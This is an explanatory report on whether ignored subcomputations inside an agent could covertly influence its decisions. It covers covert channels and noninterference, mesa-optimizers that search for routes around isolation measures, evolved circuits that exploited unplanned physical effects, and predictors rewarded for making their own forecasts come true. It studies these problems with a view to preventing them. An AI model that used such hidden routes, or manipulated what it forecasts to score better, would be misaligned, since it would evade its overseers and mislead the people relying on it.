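# Would an Ignored Part of an Agent's Computation Look for Covert Ways to Influence It?

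## What it means to ignore a subcomputation, and how it could still influence the choice

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses among actions by how well they serve some goal. A single choice usually takes many smaller computations, such as forecasting, comparing plans, simulating other parties and checking the agent's own code. Most of these are meant to shape the choice. But the agent or its builders allow some to run on the understanding that they will not affect the choice, or will affect it only through one result.

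An ignored, or whitelisted, subcomputation is one that the agent allows to run because it believes the computation has no effect on its choice beyond any stated output. The stated output is the one result, if any, that the agent is supposed to use. The agent's belief can be mistaken. The computation may influence the choice by accident, or it might contain a process that searches for ways to do so. The mistake could do much more harm in the second case, because the influence would push the choice in a particular direction.

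For example, a planner might have one minute to pick the day's route for a cargo ship. Besides its own search, it runs two programs in that minute. One is a weather model that returns the probability of a gale along the usual route. The other tests newly written code on made-up inputs, and the planner throws the result away. The planner spends the rest of the minute going down a list of candidate routes, a hundred per second, and then takes the best one it has examined.

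Both programs are ignored subcomputations, but in different senses. The planner discards the test routine's result altogether, so nothing about that routine should affect the route. It uses the weather model's gale probability for one stated purpose, judging the danger of a gale, and ignores everything else about the model's run, including how long it took, what it wrote to disk, and which intermediate maps it drew. The understanding covers the purpose as well as the output, so a planner that also used the probability's last digit to break ties between routes would be using it for something nobody approved.

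The usual reason for ignoring a computation is that checking a program in detail takes much more work than deciding it doesn't matter. Decision theory gives another reason. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver will swerve on learning that the other has locked the steering wheel, the other has a reason to lock it. The first driver may do better by committing beforehand not to respond to that news. Decision theorists call this kind of commitment updateless, and Martín Soto discussed such commitments in two forum posts of February 2024, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* and *The lattice of partial updatelessness*. If an agent learns everything first and decides afterwards what to use, the information can sway the decision to set it aside. The agent therefore has to decide what to ignore before the result arrives,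 when it knows least about what the computation will do.

### Covert routes

A covert route is any path by which a subcomputation can affect the choice other than the intended use of its stated output. The ship's planner has at least five kinds of covert route.

The most obvious way a subcomputation can still influence the choice is through its running time. If a test routine takes twenty seconds instead of five, the planner has time to check 4,000 routes instead of 5,500 (setting aside the weather model's own running time). If the best route is number 5,200 on the list, the planner won't reach it, and the ship will take a different one. Memory use works similarly, since a routine that fills the machine's memory can force the planner to keep a shorter list of candidates. The subcomputation can also change shared state, which is anything it modifies and the planner later reads, such as a file,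 a common variable or the position of a random-number generator they both use. It can affect the hardware too, for example when heavy computation heats the processor and makes it slow down. Finally, the content of the stated output can influence the choice. Suppose the planner avoids the usual route whenever the gale probability exceeds 30%, and the data would support either 29% or 31%. Whatever leads the weather model to report one figure rather than the other then also determines the route.

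Computer security has a similar but slightly narrower concept, the covert channel. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, distinguish legitimate channels, which are a program's declared outputs, from covert channels, which carry information through mechanisms that nobody intended for that purpose, such as system load, file locks and power consumption. The slides also list timing channels, which convey information by when something happens rather than by what happens. A covert route, as used here, includes all of these and also the misuse of a declared output, because a doctored gale probability can affect what the ship does just as a slow test can.

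According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. The planner's one-minute limit, for example, is sensible because a ship cannot wait forever, but it also lets the test routine's running time influence the route.

Influencing a choice also differs from leaking information, which requires someone to read a signal and interpret it. The seconds lost to the test routine can change the route even if the planner never measures or interprets its running time. But an effect on the planner can leave the choice unchanged. If none of the 1,500 unexamined routes would have been chosen, the slow test changed the planner's computation but not the ship's route.

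### Noninterference

An ignored subcomputation is supposed to have a property called noninterference, which means that changing one part of a system makes no difference to what another part observes or does. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, defines it for security domains, the parts of a system that a policy keeps apart. One domain is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other sees afterwards.

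For an agent's choice the condition fits in a line. Let x stand for everything the agent is supposed to take into account, and let s stand for the subcomputation's whole behaviour, including its result, its running time and whatever it leaves behind in the machine. Write d(x, s) for the choice that the agent then makes. If the agent discards the result altogether, noninterference requires, for every x,

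d(x, s) = d(x, s′) for all s and s′.

The condition is weaker if the agent may use a stated output of the subcomputation, o(s). Then d(x, s) must equal d(x, s′) whenever o(s) = o(s′). For example, two runs of the weather model that give the same gale probability must lead to the same route, even if they differ in other ways. The first formula is the special case in which o(s) is constant.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, who introduced the property in 1982, defined it to mean that deleting every command one group of users gave must leave the outputs the other group sees unchanged. For the ship, this means the planner should choose the same route if the test routine never runs. The two versions agree, because if every behaviour s leads to the same choice as no behaviour, then any two behaviours lead to the same choice as each other.

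Noninterference is a relation between runs, so no record of a single run can establish it. An engineer who reads yesterday's log learns which route the planner chose given yesterday's s, but not which route it would have chosen given a different s. Even a thousand test runs that all end in the same route cover only a thousand behaviours, which is weak evidence of noninterference if the subcomputation contains something that searches for a behaviour that would change the route.

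The condition also applies to the system as a whole, not to each step. A planner could copy the test result into a variable and still satisfy the condition, if it overwrote the variable before reading it. A planner that never copied the result could still violate the condition by skipping one of its own steps whenever the test failed.

The relaxed formula also has a gap, because it doesn't limit how the weather model arrives at its number. If the model returns 31% instead of 29%, the outputs differ, so the formula allows the planner to choose a different route. Even with a perfect proof of noninterference, the content of the stated output can therefore steer the planner. Preventing this requires separate assurance about how the model computes the number, or about how much harm any number could do.

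### Why a proof holds only for a model

Noninterference is a mathematical statement, so people can prove it of a system, but the proof is about a model of the system and doesn't cover anything the model omits. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, lecture slides on Goguen and Meseguer's paper, sets out four stages: determine what security a community needs, express the need as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the system meets the requirement. The model in that paper is a machine that produces outputs and changes state as users issue operations.

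Suppose the planner's engineers model their machine by its variables and instructions, without a clock. In that model, the test routine writes to no variable that the planner reads, so the engineers can prove that it doesn't affect the route. But on the real machine the test routine and the planner share a one-minute limit, so a slow test still changes the route. If the engineers add a clock to the model, the proof fails. They can repair the design by giving the test routine exactly ten seconds, whether it needs them or not. The new proof is sound for the new model, but that model leaves out heat. A test routine that works the processor hard for its ten seconds can heat it enough to slow the planner for the other fifty.

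Each round closes a real route. Unlike testing, a proof covers every s that the model can express, including the ones a clever search would find. But it is hard to know when the model is complete. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how to stop a borrowed program from passing its user's data to the program's owner. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

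A more basic objection to the formula is that it treats s as an input that could take other values while everything else stays fixed. A deterministic test routine with fixed inputs has exactly one behaviour, so asking what the planner would do if the routine behaved otherwise is asking about something logically impossible. The function d(x, s) makes sense only after someone has drawn a boundary around the routine and treated it as a replaceable part. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that belong to the world they act on, explains why the boundary is hard to draw. It contrasts a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen, with an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings. The second agent has no well-defined input and output channels, and has to reason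 about itself as one more physical system with parts that can work at cross purposes. Noninterference can still be useful, but d(x, s) belongs to the engineers' model of the planner, and the physical planner has no part already marked off as s.

### Three ways influence can arise

An open route shows only that influence is possible. What travels along it depends on where the influence comes from.

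Accidental leakage is influence through a covert channel that nothing selected or sought. On some mornings the test routine runs slowly because its made-up inputs happen to be long, so the planner examines fewer routes. These slowdowns are no more likely on mornings when the route matters, and they don't tend to push the ship in any particular direction.

Outer selection occurs when a search or training process outside the subcomputation keeps whichever version scores well. Suppose the shipping company maintains twenty versions of the test routine, and each month copies, with small changes, the version whose voyages cost least. One version runs for twenty seconds, so the planner stops early in its list, where the routes happen to be cautious. In a stormy season, this slow version's voyages cost least, so the company copies it. After enough months, the company could have a test routine whose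 running time suits its voyages, although the routine contains no search and nobody set out to tune it. The company might even be glad of the savings. But the routine would still affect the route, and an engineer who removed it believing otherwise would be surprised when the routes changed.

Inner search is search that the subcomputation itself carries out for outputs or actions that serve a goal. A process that searches for an option that scores highly on some objective is an optimizer, and here the optimizer is inside the part that the agent means to ignore. It may be there by design, or it may arise unintentionally. Demski and Garrabrant warn that anyone who searches a space rich enough to contain agents has to worry that the result will itself be an optimizer, perhaps with a slightly different objective. An optimizer produced by another optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer. For example,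 training can produce a network that itself searches. "Daemon" is an older forum term for an optimizer that arises inside a system under heavy optimization, usually with a goal of its own.

One of these origins can lead to another. An accidental slowdown creates a route for influence, selection keeps the versions that exploit it, and strong enough selection may favour a version that searches for such routes itself. We still need to distinguish the origins, because a remedy for one may not work for another. Fixing the company's scoring rule would end the selection for slow tests but would not remove an optimizer already in the code.

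Four questions sort the cases:

1. Is there an optimizer inside the subcomputation?
2. Would influence over the choice serve its goal?
3. What must it know about the outside?
4. Which route is open?

For inner search to end in deliberate influence, the first two answers must be yes, the optimizer must have the necessary knowledge, and some means of influence must be available. Suppose the test routine exercises the new code by having it play chess against itself. This involves a strong optimizer, but its objective concerns only chess, so it has no reason to influence the ship's route. Its running time may still affect the choice by accident. If its goal did depend on where the ship goes, then to use running time deliberately it would also have to represent, in some form, that a planner exists, that time spent on the test leaves the planner less time, and roughly where the favoured route stands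 on the list. Even with that knowledge, it would need some other means of influence if the machine allotted every test a fixed ten seconds.

Accidental leakage depends only on the fourth question. Under outer selection, the answer to the first question may be no, and the questions about goal and knowledge then apply to the selecting process. The information about storms was in the company's accounts, not in the slow test routine, and each month the choice of which version to copy passed some of it on.

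### What aim adds to a leak

Leakage and search differ in the size of the loss they cause. Suppose the planner makes 10,000 decisions, of which only 10 matter. Flipping any one of those 10, so that the planner does the opposite of what it would have done, causes a loss of 100, while flipping any other decision causes no loss.

A leak that flips 1% of decisions at random makes about 100 flips. Each of the ten important decisions has a 1% chance of being flipped, so the leak flips 0.1 of them on average, for an expected loss of 10. The chance that it flips at least one is a little under 10%. An optimizer that is also limited to 100 flips, has a goal that the damage serves, and can identify the important decisions will flip all ten. It needs only ten of its 100 flips to cause a loss of 1,000, a hundred times the leak's expected loss.

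Because of those spare flips, tightening the limit helps less than one would hope. Suppose K of N decisions are important, flipping an important one causes a loss of c, and B flips are allowed. The expected loss from random flipping is BKc/N, while the loss from aimed flipping is c times B or K, whichever is smaller.

| Flips allowed | Expected loss, random flips | Loss, aimed flips |
|---|---|---|
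| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |

Cutting the allowance from 100 flips to 10 reduces the random loss tenfold but leaves the aimed loss unchanged. To bring the aimed loss down to 10, the original random loss, the engineers would have to allow only one flip in every ten batches of 10,000 decisions, a thousandth of the original allowance.

The answers to the second and third questions change these figures. An optimizer that knows only that the ten important decisions are among 1,000 candidates will hit one of them on average with its 100 flips, causing a loss of 100, which is ten times the random loss and a tenth of the fully informed one. An optimizer whose goal has nothing to do with the ten might use its flips elsewhere and cause the planner no loss. The loss of 1,000 is a worst case that requires the optimizer's goal and knowledge to happen to line up with what the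 planner has at stake.

In computer security, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information a program can leak need not limit the harm. A program that does not reason strategically has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a customer's file rather than any other part of it. A strategic program can use a very small channel to leak exactly that fact. In this report's terms, a bound on channel capacity, the most information in bits that a route can carry per use, does not by itself provide a harm bound, a limit on the worst loss that the subcomputation can cause.

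How much it matters which decisions are flipped depends on how concentrated the stakes are. If the same total loss of 1,000 is spread evenly over the 10,000 decisions, each flip loses 0.1, so 100 flips lose 10 whether or not they are targeted. Schroeder de Witt grants the equivalent point about information: where the harm is diffuse across many bits of a record, ordinary reduction of capacity is often enough.

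His argument applies only partly to the planner. It assumes a sender and a receiver who both reason, and who share enough common knowledge to agree, without discussing it, on which fact the signal is about. The planner is not looking for a message from the test routine and has no reason to act on one. An optimizer inside the routine would therefore have to find an effect that influences the planner without its cooperation, as the lost seconds do.

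## Evolved circuits that used unplanned physical effects

The example of the shipping company and its slow test routine was invented, but researchers at the University of Sussex have produced real cases of outer selection. In two experiments, they used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and makes the next generation by copying the better designs with random changes. Every score came from running the candidate on physical hardware, so any physical effect that raised the score could help a design get copied, even if the experimenters had not thought of it.

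### Thompson's tone discriminator

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. It had to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He gave a genetic algorithm a ten-by-ten corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire. Each cell could compute a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified the settings of all hundred cells.

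The task is easy for a circuit that can time the input against a clock or a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while the two tones have periods of about 0.1 and 1 millisecond, so many people thought that no arrangement of a hundred such cells could tell the tones apart.

The run began with 50 random strings. To score a design, the equipment configured the chip, played ten half-second tones (five of each frequency, in random order) and integrated the output voltage over each tone. If i(t) is the reading for tone t, then

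fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i(t) over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of i(t) over the 10 kHz tones) |.

The score rises as the average output voltages for the two tones move apart. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but when Thompson set both to 1, small frequency-dependent effects in the integrator raised the scores of circuits that merely connected the input to the output, and the population could not evolve beyond them. Before the main run, he chose constants that gave these useless circuits a score of zero. This removed one unplanned way to score well, which depended on the measuring equipment.

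The algorithm copied each generation's best design unchanged into the next. It bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best design averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one, and it made an average of 2.7 random changes to each new string. The best of the original 50 put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 650 the output clearly differed between the tones, and by generation 3,500 it looked perfect on the oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, for a total of about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

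### Cells with no wired path to the output

Thompson then tried to work out which cells the final circuit needed. First he traced every path through the wires and cells to the output, and removed everything else. About half of the circuit remained.

He then tested the chip itself. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its function output to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If performance fell, the program removed the clamp; otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell. By the end the working part of the circuit came down to 32 cells, and it included some that the path-tracing had ruled out. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, badly degraded the circuit, although no other cell used its function output. (Two live connections did pass through that cell,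 but the clamp left them alone.)

Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. He did not establish which.

A designer who read the wiring diagram would have ignored these cells, as the ship's engineers ignored the test routine, because nothing downstream uses their result. Clamping tests noninterference directly, whereas path-tracing tests it only in a model where influence travels along wires. The unwired cells met the noninterference condition in that model but violated it on the chip, whatever the mechanism was.

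The clamping test could miss cells that mattered only slightly. The clamping program could not detect the loss from clamping any one of certain cells in the top-left corner, but the loss was obvious once it had clamped them all. Thompson had to finish the job by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. An engineer testing the ship's planner could have the same problem. Suppose twelve small background programs each take a tenth of a second from the planner, enough time to check ten more routes, and the best route lies sixty places beyond the point where the planner stops. An engineer who switches off any one of the twelve sees no change in the ship's route and concludes that the program doesn't matter. Switching off all twelve lets the planner check another 120 routes, so it finds the best one and the ship goes a different way.

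### The oscillator that picked up radio

Paul Layzell set out to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, without the capacitor that conventional oscillators use for timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes ten transistors plugged into a board of electronic switches, which the genetic algorithm set. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) gives the number of switches as roughly 1,500.

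As in Thompson's experiment, the algorithm chose parents by rank and preserved the best design. Bird and Layzell report 20 runs but not how many generations each one took. The score combined the amplitude a of the output with its frequency f, both averaged over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and a otherwise.

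Here k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, so their ratio rewards a steady tone. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so selection had nothing to build on in preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. As a compromise, Layzell separately rewarded the amplitude of any output signal, even noise, to get evolution started.

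Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they produced only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with an unstable frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that those signals happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the board served as an aerial. An open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs, which the experimenters confirmed by bringing a hand close to the circuit and seeing the output voltage rise.

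To avoid false scores, the experimenters set the threshold at 60 Hz, above the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. They also measured frequency with a dedicated converter to prevent aliasing, an error in which a fast signal, sampled too rarely, looks like a slower one. *Evolving oscillators in silico*, a 1999 paper listed by Nokia, describes evolved circuits that met their target by aliasing a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the intended frequency. Layzell's precautions covered the false signals he had in mind, but not the one from the computers in the room.

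### What did the searching

Each candidate radio circuit was only a fixed setting of switches. It did not compare options during its trial or between trials, and it had no access to its score. The same was true of Thompson's circuit of a hundred cells. Neither circuit contained an optimizer, so neither had a goal that influence could serve or any use for knowledge about the room. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reported that the radio circuit had "cheated" and "hacked the system", which wrongly suggests that it had an aim and looked for a way around a rule.

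The genetic algorithm did all the searching, and it contained no theory of radio or electromagnetic coupling. It received only one score per candidate. If a random change to a cell's settings shifted a neighbour's timing usefully, the design scored slightly higher and left more copies, which further changes could build on. Selection acted on whole designs, so it may not have favoured the unwired cells for their side effects. The rest of the circuit may instead have adjusted to whatever those cells were doing. In either case, the output came to depend on them.

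These experiments show that a covert route can end up serving an objective even though nothing inside the ignored subcomputation has any objective. An engineer who inspects a component and finds no search in it therefore can't conclude that it is safe to ignore, because selection from outside the component could still have produced such a route. To rule that out, the engineer also has to know how the component was developed, and in particular whether versions of it were kept or discarded according to a score that the route could affect.

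Both experiments ran into limits of this kind of selection. It needs a score that can improve in small steps. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, failed, much as Layzell's preliminary runs did. A route that helps only after several coordinated changes, each useless alone, is hard for selection to find, whereas an optimizer that understood the route could plan all the changes at once. The effect must also be steady from trial to trial, or designs that exploit it in one trial will lose their advantage in the next.

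Scoring the candidates in simulation would remove at most part of the problem. Bird and Layzell argue that simulated evolution cannot in practice produce a new kind of sensor like the radio, because the programmer has to specify in advance every way the surroundings can affect the circuit. If they are right, selection in a simulation cannot favour a physical route that the simulation leaves out, but it can still favour designs that exploit errors in the simulation. Once someone builds the winning design, the omitted effects can influence it again, but only by accident, because selection has not tuned the design to use them.

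### What happens when the conditions change

The circuits depended heavily on the conditions they evolved in. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced. Its output began to flicker for one tone at 43 °C, with a 60-watt bulb beside the chip, and for the other at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open. Some of Layzell's oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and replacing transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, his circuits had evolved to use the oscilloscope as a path to ground, and failed when he disconnected it.

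More recent work on modern chips has found the same dependence. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a pulse generator over 100 generations and then loaded the best design onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third produced a quite different frequency. A ring oscillator that they designed by hand also varied between chips, but it worked on all four, at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the evolved circuit's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero, and it recovered once the chip had cooled. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a replication of Thompson's experiment that produced a tone discriminator on a current chip, so the original success was not limited to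 1990s hardware.

None of these circuits compensated on its own for the condition it had lost. When Thompson moved his best design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and after 100 more generations (some 5,000 trials), a design worked perfectly there. The population adapted through further selection, and without that selection a single design would have stayed about 7% worse.

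Means of influence found by selection and by inner search differ most in what happens after they are blocked. Suppose the ship's engineers give the test routine a fixed ten seconds, which blocks influence through timing. If the company has stopped copying and altering the routine, the slow version loses that influence and does not search for another means. If the monthly copying continues, the company may end up, after many months, with a version that heats the processor instead. But an optimizer inside the routine, with a stake in the ship's route and enough knowledge of the machine, could switch to heat that same morning, without anyone scoring or copying it.

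Closing a route and checking whether the influence returns while the code stays the same is an unreliable test for an optimizer. An optimizer can fail the test because it has identified only one route, or for the same reasons any other program fails when conditions change. A design with no optimizer can pass, because selection can produce designs that cope with change if the trials include it. Thompson's circuit gave the right answer for many tones that were not used during its evolution, including everything from 4.5 kHz to 10 kHz. He also planned to score each design on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping that the surviving designs would work on any chip of that type. A circuit evolved that way might keep working after an engineer closed one of its routes, even though it contained no search.

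## Predictors whose forecasts change what they forecast

The evolved circuits depended on side effects that a designer would have overlooked. A predictor, however, can influence events through the forecasts the agent asked it for, because people act on them.

Suppose the ship's planner also runs a trained predictor, which gives the probability that a port along the way will run short of fuel next week. The planner uses this number only to decide whether to refuel there, but the company also sends it to its other captains. When the probability is high, they fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. The planner then has to plan around a shortage that the forecast helped cause. The forecast is the predictor's stated output, but its effect on the fuel supply is a covert route, because the planner uses the number only as information about the port.

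Researchers call a forecast performative when it changes what it forecasts. Training usually rewards a predictor for low error, and one way to get low error is to make events easier to predict.

### Why the accurate forecast scores worst

Let p be the forecast and q the probability of a shortage once the captains have read it. Suppose that

q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

When the forecast probability of a shortage is p, the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 0.2 therefore leads to a shortage with probability 0.26, and a forecast of 0.9 leads to one with probability 0.82. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.5, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.8p. This is called the self-consistent forecast, or fixed point.

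Now score the predictor by squared error. It loses (1 − p)² if the shortage happens and p² if it doesn't, so its expected loss is

L(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − 2p) + p².

Substituting for q gives

L(p) = (0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − 2p) + p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

Since p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, the one accurate forecast has the worst expected loss of all.

| Forecast | Probability it produces | Expected loss |
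|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

We can see why by writing the same loss as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. If the forecast can't affect the event, q is fixed and the predictor can reduce only the first term, so it does best by reporting q. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster without influence does best by reporting its actual belief. When the forecast does affect the event, it changes both terms. Moving from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.01 to the first term because the forecast becomes slightly less accurate, but takes 0.16 off the second because the port becomes much more predictable.

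Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected loss, although one leaves the port short of fuel one week in ten and the other nine weeks in ten.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied linear responses like this one, with a range of slopes, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Weaker influence doesn't always mean a smaller error. If the shortage probability were 0.2 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0 would have an expected loss of only 0.2, but it would be wrong by 20 percentage points, compared with 10 in the original example. The paper also proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are responses with exactly one self-consistent forecast where some other forecast scores better. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses,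 the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced.

### Which forecast training reaches

A predictor that could score better at 0 or 1 won't necessarily end up there. Suppose its current forecast is 0.6, so the shortage probability is 0.58. An ordinary training step treats last week's outcomes as fixed data. The forecast is slightly too high for those outcomes, so the step lowers it. If the company refits the predictor to the observed frequency each time, the forecasts go 0.6, 0.58, 0.564 and so on towards 0.5. A step that used the same loss function but also counted the forecast's effect on the captains would follow the slope of L(p), which is 0.6(1 − 2p), or −0.12 at p = 0.6. Because the slope is negative, the step would raise the forecast, and further steps would take it to 1.

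Oesterheld and colleagues showed that training that holds the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast converges to self-consistent forecasts if the forecast's influence is weak enough. They suggest that a predictor trained only on historical data might never learn to take its own effects into account.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote a short story about a forecasting machine, Predict-O-Matic, in which the characters disagree about whether a system trained only to predict well would come to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The fuel example gives each side some support. Ordinary training steps lead to a forecast of 0.5. But if the company ran twenty versions of the predictor, each at its own port, and copied whichever had the lowest loss, selection would favour a version that always forecasts 1. Its average weekly loss is 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the accurate version.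 This would happen even if the favoured version were a single stored number with no model of the captains. A predictor that itself searched for the forecast with the lowest expected loss could reach the same forecast without selection, but it would have to know that captains read the forecast and roughly how they respond.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods exploit this kind of influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. They call an incentive hidden if the algorithm behaves as if the incentive were absent, and revealed if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

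In the first test, a learner predicts two random quantities, both with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step, so a poor prediction now makes a later one easier.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The experimenters trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it has then exploited its effect on the future.

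Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, and failures were more common when populations were bigger or there were fewer training steps between rounds of copying. A learner in the first test is just a pair of adjustable numbers, which is too simple to contain an optimizer, so the behavior came from the outer selection, as it did with the evolved circuits.

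A longer view of the future only partly explained the cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer learning process that maximized total reward over a set number of steps, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one. Population-based training could produce cooperation even when it measured reward over a single step, likely because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit.

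The same correlation misled Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, even without an outer loop. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, most of its experience of cooperating came after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the experimenters gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the cooperative state; otherwise it always learned to defect.

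They also built a simple news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and user types that liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, and its users' interests changed more. This larger change appeared only above 60% accuracy; below that, recommenders caused less change with population-based training than without it. They designed the environment so that recommendations would change users' interests, so the experiment shows that the training method can increase this change, but not that real recommenders cause it. The models were also tiny by later standards; the recommender had a single hidden layer of 100 units.

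Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the future easier, the next learner to arrive benefits. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the ordinary level, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and copying after every step. Context swapping had little effect on the shift in the recommender. They thought it unsuitable there because the copies of the environment became different, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another.

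Context swapping would not help at the fuel port either. It separates a learner from the later benefits of its actions, but a forecast of 1 lowers the predictor's loss in the same week. The predictor would therefore still benefit if predictors rotated between ports every week.

### Removing an incentive instead of closing a route

The ship's engineers could stop the test routine from influencing anything through its timing by giving it a fixed ten seconds. They can't block the predictor's influence in the same way, because a forecast is useless if it never reaches anyone. But they could try to design the scoring, or the way the predictor chooses its forecasts, so that influence doesn't help it.

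Closing a route stops every program from using it, whatever the program's goal, but leaves other routes open. Removing an incentive can protect against routes nobody has thought of, but only if the optimizer has the goal the engineers had in mind.

Removing a predictor's incentive to influence what it forecasts also leaves accidental effects in place, so a predictor with no reason to cause a shortage can still cause one. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, where an agent can do better by influencing something, from an impact incentive, which also covers influence that is a side effect.

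The most direct approach is to look for a better scoring rule. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, some rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the probability it produces. Such a rule must penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than equal errors at others, and the disparity grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases. A predictor trained this way might forecast well when the probability is near two-thirds and badly when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

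Even a perfectly accurate predictor would have some influence over the outcome. In their example, a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published. The expected squared error of an accurate forecast is p(1 − p), or 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. The predictor would therefore score better by forecasting 10% or 90% than 60%, and forecasting 90% would make a run 90% likely.

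Another approach is to forecast the event separately for each thing readers might do. The company's predictor could give one probability of a shortage if the captains fill up early and another if they don't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the conditions it lists. But ordinary scoring rules can still reward false forecasts. The company only sees what happens under the action the captains take, so the predictor could misstate the odds for the less predictable action to steer the captains away from it.

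One of the two remedies that Boeken and colleagues propose is to score the predictor on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the probabilities that forecast produces. In the fuel example, the predictor's expected loss would then be (p − q)², without q(1 − q), the term it could reduce by making the port more predictable. This loss equals 0.04(p − 0.5)², which is lowest at p = 0.5. Nobody observes q, but the company could estimate (p − q)² if it had two independent outcomes, y and y′ (each 1 for a shortage and 0 otherwise), that followed the same forecast under the same conditions, because (p − y)(p − y′) averages to (p − q)². That might be possible with many similar ports, but a single port has only one outcome each week.

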